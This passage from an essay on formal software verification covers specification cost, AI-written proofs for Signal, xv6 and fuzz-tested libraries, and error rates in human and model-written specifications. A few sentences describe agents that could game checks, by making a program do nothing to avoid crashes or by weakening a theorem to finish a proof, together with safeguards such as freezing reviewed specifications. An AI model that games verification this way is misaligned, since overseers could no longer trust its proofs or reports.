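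The version for Nagini, a Python verifier, describes the database as well as the object. It requires the program to issue exactly one deletion command, for the right object, and to return the count the command reported. The program must also clear the identifier if the deletion succeeds and leave it alone if the database rejects the deletion. The version for Velvet, another verifier, takes the count as given and requires only that the program clear the identifier and pass on the count unchanged. Both versions reject the original bug, but a program could satisfy the shorter Velvet version while sending unnecessary commands to the database.

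Checking took 19.9 seconds for the version that models the database and 3.5 seconds for one that leaves it out. These times also depend on the software. Nagini averages 25.8 seconds over all 500 fixes and Velvet 6.0, so comparisons within each system are more informative. The researchers repeated the exercise on a second set of tasks, in which the average fix changed 146 lines of code instead of 14. Nagini's average rose only to 29.4 seconds, and the other two systems became faster. The specifications for the larger fixes described slightly fewer functions on average, because most of the changed lines did not affect the behaviour being specified. Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that the cost depends on how much of the program a specification describes rather than on the size of the change.

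These figures are for machine time, but people writing specifications face the same choice. An engineer who specifies the bedroom rule for a household robot can take "someone is asleep" as given, or can also describe the sensor, the door and the residents' habits. The second specification guarantees more, but its author has many more chances to make a mistake.

For 22 of the 266 larger fixes, none of the three systems could express the difference between the old and new code. Most of these 22 only renamed or moved code, which matters to programmers but doesn't change any value the program computes.

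Testing the specifications took far longer than checking the proofs. Across both sets of tasks, the verifiers took 8.4 hours to check every accepted specification against its reference program. They took another 87 hours to run 23,482 test programs to find out whether the specifications accepted the correct ones and rejected the deliberately wrong ones.

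## If AI writes the proofs, does the specification become the main cost?

In seL4, the proof took about 33 times as long as the written specification, so making proofs easier to produce could change which part takes the most work. In 2026, several teams had AI agents write the proofs for real software, sometimes millions of lines in a few weeks. The teams still needed specifications. One team reviewed statements that models had drafted, another converted existing tests into specifications, and two researchers at MIT stated a theorem about what appears on a computer's console.

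### Starting from a protocol or from old tests

AlphaProof Code is a system of AI agents that writes proofs about compiled programs. Google DeepMind announced it in November 2026 with proofs about Signal, an encrypted messaging app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security goals and describe how the processor executes instructions. That is about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line.

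The exact ratio is uncertain. The page summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure, "over three million lines", which would make the ratio about 115 to 1. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) seems to count the processor model on top of the 26,000 lines, so the length of the security specification alone is unclear. The article's headline credits humans with writing those lines, but its text says that several models translated the security goals into formal statements and that human experts reviewed every one.

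AI Founders also repeats a report in The Register that five people did the work in four weeks, or at most 20 person-weeks. It cites WIRED as reporting that Google declined to disclose the computing cost and that the team built on earlier formal verification of Signal. Some of the work of deciding what to prove probably happened before the four weeks began.

The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to set up a one-to-one conversation and exchange messages. They establish, for example, that someone who steals today's keys cannot read older messages. They assume the underlying cryptography is sound and do not cover key generation, memory safety, deniability, five other modules of the library, or the Signal app. To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the program, and the agents proved that each one broke a security theorem. Two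 bugs are a small sample, but this result is better evidence than any line count that the specification excludes some faulty programs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that avoided writing new specifications. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, starting from their fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes.

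*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses software to turn each fuzz test into a theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, with no illegal memory access or failed check. Nobody writes any part of this statement by hand. Claude then proves it in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. If Claude finds a genuine bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. An agent could also stop a program crashing by making it do nothing, so the system penalises repairs and logs them for auditing.

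Claude did this for 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs along the way. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per test. Some tests check for more than crashes, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the theorems cover those checks too. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard.

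In each case, other people had already decided much of what counts as correct. Cryptographers had designed Signal's protocol, library developers had written the fuzz tests, and a standards body had published the rules for zlib.

### What a short theorem saves

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that students use to learn how kernels work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. It took 102 days, including the time to build a framework for reasoning about the processor.

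The main theorem concerns only the power switch and the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers a few other commands, combinations of those commands, and files that must survive a power failure.

Many intermediate specifications connect the console to the processor's instructions, such as what a file-system function guarantees to the code that calls it. If a guarantee is too weak or too strong, one of the proofs fails. Once every proof succeeds, Rocq has checked that the program and the model of the machine together imply the theorem about the console. A reader can then audit the theorem and the model and ignore everything in between, even if the intermediate specifications are needlessly complicated.

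This saves auditing, but people still have to do some of the design work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The saving also applies only to what the top-level theorem covers. An intermediate specification only has to be strong enough to prove that the console output is right, so it can omit anything the console doesn't reveal. The xv6 theorem doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, and a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 in an emulator easily shows that it does respond. If a user overwrites the shell program, the theorem no longer specifies what the console will show, although it still guarantees that the kernel's internal rules hold.

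A short theorem doesn't make the model of the machine any shorter either, and a mistake in the model carries over into every proof that uses it. Besides 11 bugs in the kernel, the xv6 project found one in the official model of the RISC-V processor and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a related gap. Running random inputs through a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code underneath the program.

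The household tasks show when this approach stops working. For task B, the top-level theorem could be that every item reaches the basket and the robot stays out of the bedroom while someone sleeps there, so nobody would need to audit the gripper's specification. For task C, the top-level theorem would have to include the definition of "good order", and everyone in the household would have to read it, even if they could skip the intermediate specifications.

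### Helping people read and protect a specification

Some top-level specifications are too long or technical for the person who has to approve them. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026), one researcher spent five weeks directing a small group of AI agents, which produced a compiler, a small program that runs several tasks at once, and a processor design for manufacture. For each piece of work, the agents also wrote what Hickey calls a certificate, a simpler restatement of the specification. Lean checks that the full specification implies the certificate, so the certificate may leave out some of what the agents proved but cannot claim more than they proved.

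The system's certificates have 1,884 lines, compared with about 20,000 lines of Lean for the compiler, the multitasking program and the hardware tools. The certificates can only help with the parts that Lean covers. In the design first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from artefacts that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the rest directly in Verilog. A different kind of software checked the later steps from Verilog to the final circuit by searching for any input that makes two circuits give different outputs.

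Hickey also tried to check whether the specification matches what its author wants. The process starts with an objective in ordinary prose. Agents search it for inconsistencies and missing cases, then interview the person, and the answers become written requirements before any code exists. Hickey recorded about 37 hours of human involvement during a final period of nearly five days, but did not publish how much of that time went into specifications. The project also measured how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the result the same day because a repeat run changed it by a factor of 52. So even with this unusually detailed record, we can't tell what the specifications cost.

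An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has a reason to make the statement easier to prove. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents write all the code and proofs, and a person reviews the specifications. Software then blocks the agents from changing the reviewed specifications. Philipp tested this arrangement by planting defects, and found and fixed six weaknesses in the tools that enforce it.

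Philipp stresses that freezing a specification protects it from tampering but doesn't make it correct. His own specifications are easier to get right than most because their meaning is mathematically defined. One of them requires that whenever a checking program accepts a file, the file contains a logical formula that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. A household could also protect its definition of good order from tampering by freezing it, but would have much less assurance that the definition was right.

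### A proof about one way of using a library

Reusing fuzz tests as specifications takes almost no extra work, but Lim and colleagues object that the resulting theorems are weaker than they seem. A fuzz test usually makes one fixed series of calls to a library. A proof that the test never crashes therefore covers only that series, and other programs may call the same functions in a different order or more than once.

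The example is a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once, asking for up to 64 bytes, and closes it. The reading function has a bug that limits each request to the stream's total length instead of the length not yet read. On a first read these two lengths are equal, so the test never crashes and the theorem is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, only 24 bytes are left, and the function reads 16 bytes past the end.

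Letting the test call functions in random order would not solve the problem, because some crashes would be the caller's fault, such as when a program reads from a stream it never opened. Somebody has to specify which uses are legal, and the fuzz test doesn't contain that information.

Lim and colleagues had agents extract the rules from each library's code and documentation. The agents write rules about order in linear temporal logic, using W, a weaker version of "until" that does not require the second event ever to happen. The rule for reading is:

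(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

The rule means that no read happens before the first opening, or after a closing until the next opening. Agents then write a test, called a verification harness, which turns its input into a series of calls of any length and skips those that break the rules. Limits on values, such as how many bytes a program may request, go into the harness as ordinary code. A proof that the harness never crashes should then cover every program that follows the library's rules. In the example, the proof would fail, exposing the bug.

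Even this short harness leaves out some legal uses. It sets the number of bytes to read to a remainder after division by 64, so it reads at most 63. The stated rule also allows 64, the length the original fuzz test used. The harness stores each stream's length in a single byte, so it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes. It also forbids having two streams open at once, although the paper elsewhere counts this as legal. A proof about the harness would cover far more uses than the fuzz test does, but not every legal one. The omissions show how easily a specification of legal use can miss cases in about 50 lines of code, though this harness is an illustration and those for real libraries may not have the same faults.

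The researchers built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose fuzz-test proofs are public. On average, the share of a library's functions that its harness calls rose from 22.1 to 89.3 per cent. This figure doesn't measure whether the harness calls them in every legal order. Running the harnesses as ordinary tests also revealed new bugs.

The agents extracted 234 ordering rules, and the number per library depended little on its size. The image library leptonica (144,883 lines of code) needed two, while libreac (13,202 lines) needed 33. Two libraries needed none because they keep no state between calls. This fits the results for automata, where the relevant history can affect the effort required more than the length of the description does.

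People did little of this work. Lim and colleagues checked the harnesses against the documentation and did not have to rewrite any, though they don't report how long the checking took. But they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptography libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would be too large to review properly. Even with agents writing the specifications, the study was limited by how much people could check.

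The broader theorems are also harder to prove, and the researchers released them as open challenges for other teams. The fuzz test follows one path from a fresh start, while the harness allows call sequences of any length. The prover therefore has to find a fact that stays true after every legal call, for example, that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. For a real library, such facts involve shared memory and data that persists between calls, so the cost of the existing proofs can't be used to estimate the cost of proofs about all legal uses.

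### Has the bottleneck moved?

In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that cheap proofs would make verification an ordinary part of software development. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* similarly argues that AI can automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of verification and make it easier for non-experts.

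Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue shared by several programs. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or something else. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations other programs can interrupt. A prover can't make these choices because they define what it has to prove.

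Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to shift towards specifications, so the two sides disagree mainly about how hard the remaining work is. He thought that writing a specification was much easier than writing a proof by hand. Galois and Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, both offer verification services, so neither is neutral. Tolmach and Klaus say that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. The seL4 team recorded four person-months for the written specification, so the claim holds only if much of the work on the prototype and the invariants counts as specification.

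The size of the proofs doesn't settle the matter:

| Project | Lines of proof | Per line of specification | Per line of source code | Per machine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, proof by people | 165,000 | 34 | 19 | not reported |
| Signal, proof by agents | 6.5 million | 250 | not reported | not reported |
| xv6, proof by agents | 1.6 million | not reported | 240 | 183 |
| Typical fuzz test, proof by agents | 600,000 | no handwritten specification | not reported | 33 |

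The agents' ratios are higher partly because they proved facts about compiled machine code, which involves more detail than C. Agents also have little reason to keep a proof short when nobody will read it. Longer proofs raise the ratio of proof to specification without changing the time spent on the specification. The difference between 183 and 33 lines per instruction probably reflects what the theorems cover, since xv6 has to handle several processor cores, interrupts and power failures, while the fuzz tests run as single programs.

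Time is a better measure, though the records are rough. If both xv6 researchers worked all 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year. seL4's proof took 11 to 20 person-years, depending on whether reusable tools are included, which is 20 to 36 times as much. The kernels are of similar size, but the theorems differ, and the xv6 figure leaves out the cost of running the agents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also leading experts in verified systems. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain unless proofs now take much less human labor.

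A specification can become most of the work without taking any longer to write. If seL4's proof had taken a twentieth of its 11 person-years, or about six and a half months, the four-month specification would have accounted for 38 per cent of the two together, instead of 3 per cent. If the proof had taken a hundredth of the time, the specification would have accounted for three-quarters.

These savings all come from closed properties, such as whether a program crashes or a formula has a solution, where people already agreed what would count as success. Lim and colleagues come closest to an open task, because legal use of a library depends on history and exceptions, but the library's documentation usually settles which uses are legal. None of these projects measured a comparable fall in cost for a task where people disagree about what counts as success.

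## How often do people write the wrong specification?

Mistakes in writing and approving specifications matter more as proofs get easier, because a proof can't correct a specification that was wrong from the start. Researchers have measured these mistakes mostly with short exercises that have a known right answer. Even in these exercises, specialists got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, and many people approved specifications that allowed the outcome they wanted to prevent.

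### From English to temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how often people make mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL). Two members of the team, which was based at Brown University, had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. After a pilot round, the team gave short translation exercises to students on a logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before, most of whom worked in formal methods.

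| Group | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 later students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Every group found writing formulas harder than reading them. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". Suppose the front door must stay unlocked once the smoke alarm has sounded. With a for "the alarm is sounding" and u for "the door is unlocked", the correct formula is G(a → G u). People typically write G(a → u) instead, which allows the door to lock as soon as the alarm stops.

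Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made another mistake when asked to write a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. They wrote formulas like F(r ∧ X G ¬r), apparently reading F as "the first time that". But F can refer to any moment, so the formula also allows a light that flashes five times before going off for good. The correct version is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r).

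These rates probably overstate the errors in finished work, because the participants had no real system in mind and most couldn't test their formulas. Some of the English sentences were also ambiguous. In the larger student group, 18 wrong answers fitted another reasonable reading of the sentence. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. But Greenman and colleagues point out that working with a real system won't expose every mistake. If an engineer builds the system and writes the formula from the same wrong idea, the two will agree.

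### Novices with an answer key

Alloy is a language for describing the structure of a design, with software that generates examples of what a description allows. *Right or Wrong* (Jovanovic and Sullivan, 2024) analysed 93,283 Alloy formulas that learners submitted to a teaching website. The site compares each formula with a hidden correct answer and, if they differ in meaning, shows an example that satisfies only one of them.

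The learners wrote correct formulas 37.05 per cent of the time in relational logic, which describes sets and the links between their members. They did so 23.62 per cent of the time in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", and 24.13 per cent of the time in temporal logic. Many of the incorrect formulas were ones the software could not process. Among those it could process, about 52 per cent were correct in relational logic, 34 per cent in first-order logic and 30 per cent in temporal logic.

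These figures include every retry, so people who struggled count for more. Learners got an exercise right on the first submission in 31 per cent of attempts, and eventually in 67 per cent. Those who gave up made about six submissions on average.

One exercise was to state that components built of dangerous parts are also dangerous. Twenty submissions used a formula that requires a component to be dangerous if all of its parts are. This wrongly allows a component with one dangerous part and one harmless part to count as safe. It also wrongly makes a component with no parts dangerous, because "all of its parts are dangerous" is true when there are none.

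### Can people tell what a specification allows?

A household robot's owner is more likely to approve a specification than to write one. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people, including some from formal-methods research groups, could check specifications. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

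The average score was 45 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing at random among the three answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores.

People were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves most familiar with the subject were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The researchers also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable to people, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone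 other than its authors.

In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to check specifications more carefully. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three main groups had to draw routes that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

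The two groups that drew routes scored 66 and 67 per cent, and the group that did not scored 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Three winning routes show that the robot can win, but they don't show whether it can lose, which was the question. One participant described a better approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

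### Errors in professional work

Professionals have tools, colleagues and more time, but they also write harder specifications. At IBM, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh reported in 1997 that about 20 per cent of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. The doorbell rule G(r → X d), for example, passes vacuously in any model where the bell never rings.

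The IBM team wrote that these results always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The 20 per cent therefore includes problems other than badly written formulas. It also misses formulas that are wrong without being vacuous. Ben-David later qualified the word "always". *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, written with Kupferman, acknowledges that users find some vacuity results meaningless.

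Errors also survive in systems with finished proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, which are notoriously hard to get right and which the developers had verified.

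One specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The program first confirmed that the post said "Uploaded", then checked that the post was not empty, which could never fail. It should have checked the photo instead.

The other bug is disputed. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the proof still succeeded. After that change, if a client sent the same request to add one to a counter again, the server could add one twice. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee.

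The 11 bugs in the connecting layer could also count as specification errors, because each involved a mismatch between that layer and the proof's assumptions about it. For instance, Verdi's connecting code relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, so a partial request could crash the server. Specification errors in the broad sense account for between two and 13 of the 16 bugs, depending on whether the fault is assigned to the assumptions or to the code that failed to meet them.

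This makes it hard to assess general claims about the share of specification errors. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, says that errors occur at least as often in specifications as in their implementations, but gives no data. The verified systems can't settle the question, because their developers had already used proofs to remove many of the implementation errors.

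*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey at Bosch of 41 automotive engineers with some background in formal methods. Seventy-three per cent considered it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications, and 77 per cent of those with an opinion said the same about understanding the inconsistency. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, five found formal notation hard to understand and three found it easy.

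One Bosch engineer said that anyone can see that x < 10 conflicts with x > 20, but that the conflict is already hard to find if one condition uses y instead and a rule elsewhere links y to x. Another said that specifications become hard to understand when several authors have slightly different views of what they are specifying. The survey recorded opinions, not mistakes, so it can't give an error rate, but it suggests that much of the difficulty for professionals is in how requirements fit together.

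### Do bigger and richer specifications contain more errors?

The Alloy results seem to link more expressive logics to more errors, but the length of the answers could explain the errors equally well. The model answers averaged about 4 elements in relational logic, 17 in first-order logic and 16 in temporal logic, counting each name and operator as one element. The first-order and temporal exercises, which had the longer answers, had almost the same success rate.

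On some exercises, learners even did better with first-order logic than with relational logic. The website offers its classroom and trash-can exercises in both. In the classroom set, the first submission was correct in 22 per cent of attempts with the relational version and 51 per cent with the first-order version. For the trash can, the figures were 44 and 62 per cent. These gaps may arise because different learners tried each version, or because some had already practised on the other version. Still, a language with fewer operators can force people to express a simple idea in a roundabout way, as with the lift rule that takes five nested untils in LTL.

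One expert at Bosch ranked errors in yes-or-no formulas as the easiest to spot, errors in temporal formulas as significantly harder, and errors about continuous behaviour as harder still. This is one person's experience, but it is relevant to robots, whose tasks usually involve both time and movement.

The experiments on judging specifications found no significant effect of formula size. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols in the first experiment and between 43 and 97 in the second. Siu and colleagues noticed a slight trend towards more mistakes on longer and more deeply nested formulas, and think other factors may have hidden the effect. All these specifications were short compared with what a working robot would need, so the results are weak evidence about specifications with hundreds of clauses.

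### From one clause to a hundred

Even if long specifications are no harder per clause, they offer more opportunities for error. Suppose each clause is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. As with the false detector reports in the coffee task, the probability of at least one error in n clauses is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per clause | 10 clauses | 100 clauses | 1,000 clauses |
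|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

The 28 per cent is the researchers' rate on short exercises, while the other two rates are assumptions. None of the studies described here measured the rate per clause in professional specifications after review. To keep the chance of any error in 100 clauses below 5 per cent, the rate would have to be about one in 2,000.

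Assuming independence can make the estimate too high, because mistakes tend to cluster. An author who misunderstands "until" may get every clause that uses it wrong. As an extreme case, suppose one author in 50 gets every clause wrong and the rest make no mistakes. The average error rate per clause is still 2 per cent, but the chance that a 100-clause specification contains an error is also 2 per cent, instead of the 87 per cent that independence would give. Task B is a milder case, because its thirty clauses of the form F cᵢ are copies of one pattern and will probably all be right or all be wrong.

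The estimate can also be too low, because clauses that are right separately can be wrong together. Four students split the red-light exercise into two parts:

(¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r)

The first part requires the light to come on, and the second was meant to require it to go off later for good. Each requirement is right on its own, but they need not apply to the same moment when the light is red, so the light could come on, go off and come on again. The second part has another fault, which Greenman and colleagues overlook in their explanation. Because it uses "if … then", any moment when the light is off satisfies it, so a light that flashes for ever also meets the specification.

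A specification with 10 clauses has 45 pairs that might clash like this, and one with 100 clauses has 4,950. If each pair had a 0.1 per cent chance of clashing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one clash would rise from about 4 per cent to over 99 per cent. This matters most for tasks with many exceptions, since an exception changes what another clause requires. The formula also leaves out errors of omission, such as a missing clause about the smoke alarm because nobody thought of it.

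Review lowers p. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, a rate of 2 per cent falls to 1 per cent, and the chance of an error remaining in 100 clauses falls from 87 to 63 per cent. With three reviewers who each independently caught half, that chance would fall to 22 per cent. But a reviewer may share the author's misconception and so miss the error. In the Alloy data, learners submitted 12,459 formulas whose only fault was being too permissive, and under 10 per cent of these were distinct in meaning.

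Examples can help where review by a second person does not. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents formulas for dangerous driving situations. The researchers used a tool that generates behaviour satisfying a formula, so that they could compare it with what they meant, and found it useful despite their backgrounds in logic. In the Alloy exercises, learners who saw an example that their formula got wrong raised their success rate from 31 to 67 per cent of attempts. However, the website already had the right answer, so it could choose an example that exposed the mistake. People writing a new specification have to recognise a bad example on their own, as do people using automated vacuity checks or specifications written by language models.

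### Which errors are dangerous?

A specification can be wrong by forbidding too much or by allowing too much. If a household robot's rule forbids too much, the planner may find no plan or the robot may fail to do something useful, which gives the owner a reason to investigate. If the rule allows too much, the planner still finds a plan and the proof still succeeds, so nobody has a reason to recheck the rule until the robot does something the rule should have forbidden.

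Human errors tend to make specifications too permissive, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. About 81 per cent of the wrong Alloy formulas that the software could process allowed at least one case they should have excluded, though some of these were also too strict elsewhere. Formulas that were too permissive but not too strict made up about 7 per cent of all submissions in relational logic, 14 per cent in first-order logic and 16 per cent in temporal logic. Leaving out an "always" also usually makes a requirement more permissive. Both specification bugs in the verified distributed systems would have let faulty programs pass, and the capture-the-flag players did worst on specifications that permitted a loss.

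Fonseca and colleagues propose a check for this kind of error. Their tool disables parts of a program, such as single statements, and reruns the verifier. If the program still passes, the specification may not cover what the disabled part did. For the bedroom rule, this would mean removing the robot's check for a sleeper and confirming that the proof then fails.

Errors that make a specification too strict can be harmful or hard to see. Jovanovic and Sullivan note that a person looking through generated examples can spot one that shouldn't be there, but can discover that a rule forbids too much only by noticing that an example is missing. A rule that always keeps the robot out of the bedroom may look safe until there is a fire and the sleeper needs help. An assumption that is too strict, such as that the kitchen door is always open, weakens the guarantee.

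Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, wrote in 2020 that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors (quoted by Hurley and colleagues). Some unsafe requirements accurately express what their writers intended, so better notation and more careful proofreading would prevent only some of these accidents.

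## How often do language models write the wrong specification, and what catches it?

The best language models of late 2026 usually turn a short, precise statement into a correct formal one. They make more mistakes when describing a large system, and some models silently correct errors in the original instead of translating them. Software that only checks whether a specification is well formed misses these mistakes. Researchers have developed other checks, but all of them miss some mistakes, and most need a person or an existing record of what the specification should mean.

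### Well formed but wrong

A theorem statement written in Lean compiles if Lean finds that every symbol exists and the parts fit together. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often statements compile but have the wrong meaning. They gave eight systems 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks to translate into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original.

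The most successful system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Of the statements it wrote, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent passed both judges. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed at least one judge, and a majority of the reviewers found 54 of them wrong. So at least a quarter of the statements that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook's versions.

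One of the 54 concerns sets of square matrices. The textbook says that a nonempty set that contains all products and inverses of its members also contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same but is false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three human reviewers.

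Error messages help a model write statements that compile, but they help less with preserving the meaning. Without tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127, so the number of compiled statements they rejected rose from 9 to 76. The judges accepted 82.9 per cent of the results when an agent with error messages finished in one or two steps, and 11.5 per cent when it took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, but a model that keeps editing until the errors stop may also remove part of the meaning.

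Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced translations that compiled for about 95 per cent of the same statements. GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83.3 per cent of the statements from each model, compared with 20.7 per cent when it translated them itself without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but GPT-5.2 rejected, and attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors, or about 1 per cent of all the newer models' translations that compiled. The true rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the two newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

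Research mathematics is harder to translate into Lean, partly because Lean's library often lacks the definitions it needs. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which the best agent produced translations that compiled for 61.8 per cent of research-level statements, but that matched the meaning for only 11.2 per cent. They also ran their own tests on theorems with no public Lean version. Claude Code produced a translation with the right meaning within four attempts for 41.9 per cent of these theorems, and for 79.8 per cent with help from a model they had trained to preserve meaning.

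### Describing whole systems

A specification of a real program has to match how that program behaves. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe eleven real programs in the formal specification language TLA+. They recorded the programs running and checked whether each specification allowed the recorded steps. They also checked whether each specification had the properties the program should have, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock at the same time.

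The SIGOPS article *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, from the same project, gives results for eleven newer models. Most scored close to 100 per cent on syntax, but the leading models averaged about 46 per cent on matching the recorded steps and 41 per cent on the expected properties.

The article traces many errors to models following textbook patterns. ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, stores only each server's latest vote during an election. Claude Sonnet's specification followed a common textbook pattern and added each new vote to a set without removing the old one. Whenever a server changed its vote, the specification counted both votes, so it allowed situations that never occur in ZooKeeper.

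In the 2025 tests, the models' descriptions violated 41.9 per cent of the properties that require something to happen eventually, compared with 8.3 per cent of those that rule something out. The descriptions often lacked a fairness assumption, which excludes runs in which a part of the system could act but never does. In task A, the same omission would let the household robot stand still for ever, so no proof could establish F t, that the cup eventually reaches the table.

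In 2024, Max Zuo and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested GPT-4o on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. Software could read 96.1 per cent of the translations, and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 per cent described the right one. In roughly 70 per cent of cases, a planner could have found a valid plan for the wrong task. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

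Accuracy seems to fall as the code being described gets longer. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4's description of a 213-line lock matched every recorded kind of step. Its description of a 2,159-line program that keeps copies of a database consistent matched 7.7 per cent. But the models also did poorly on three machine-generated programs, two of them under 300 lines long. The programs' variable names gave few clues to what the code was for, so length is only part of the explanation.

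There is less evidence about vague instructions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models wrote better specifications for C programs when they started from a partial formal specification than from comments in ordinary language. The paper attributes many of the errors to comments that were ambiguous or gave too little guidance. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by making one instruction gradually longer or vaguer.

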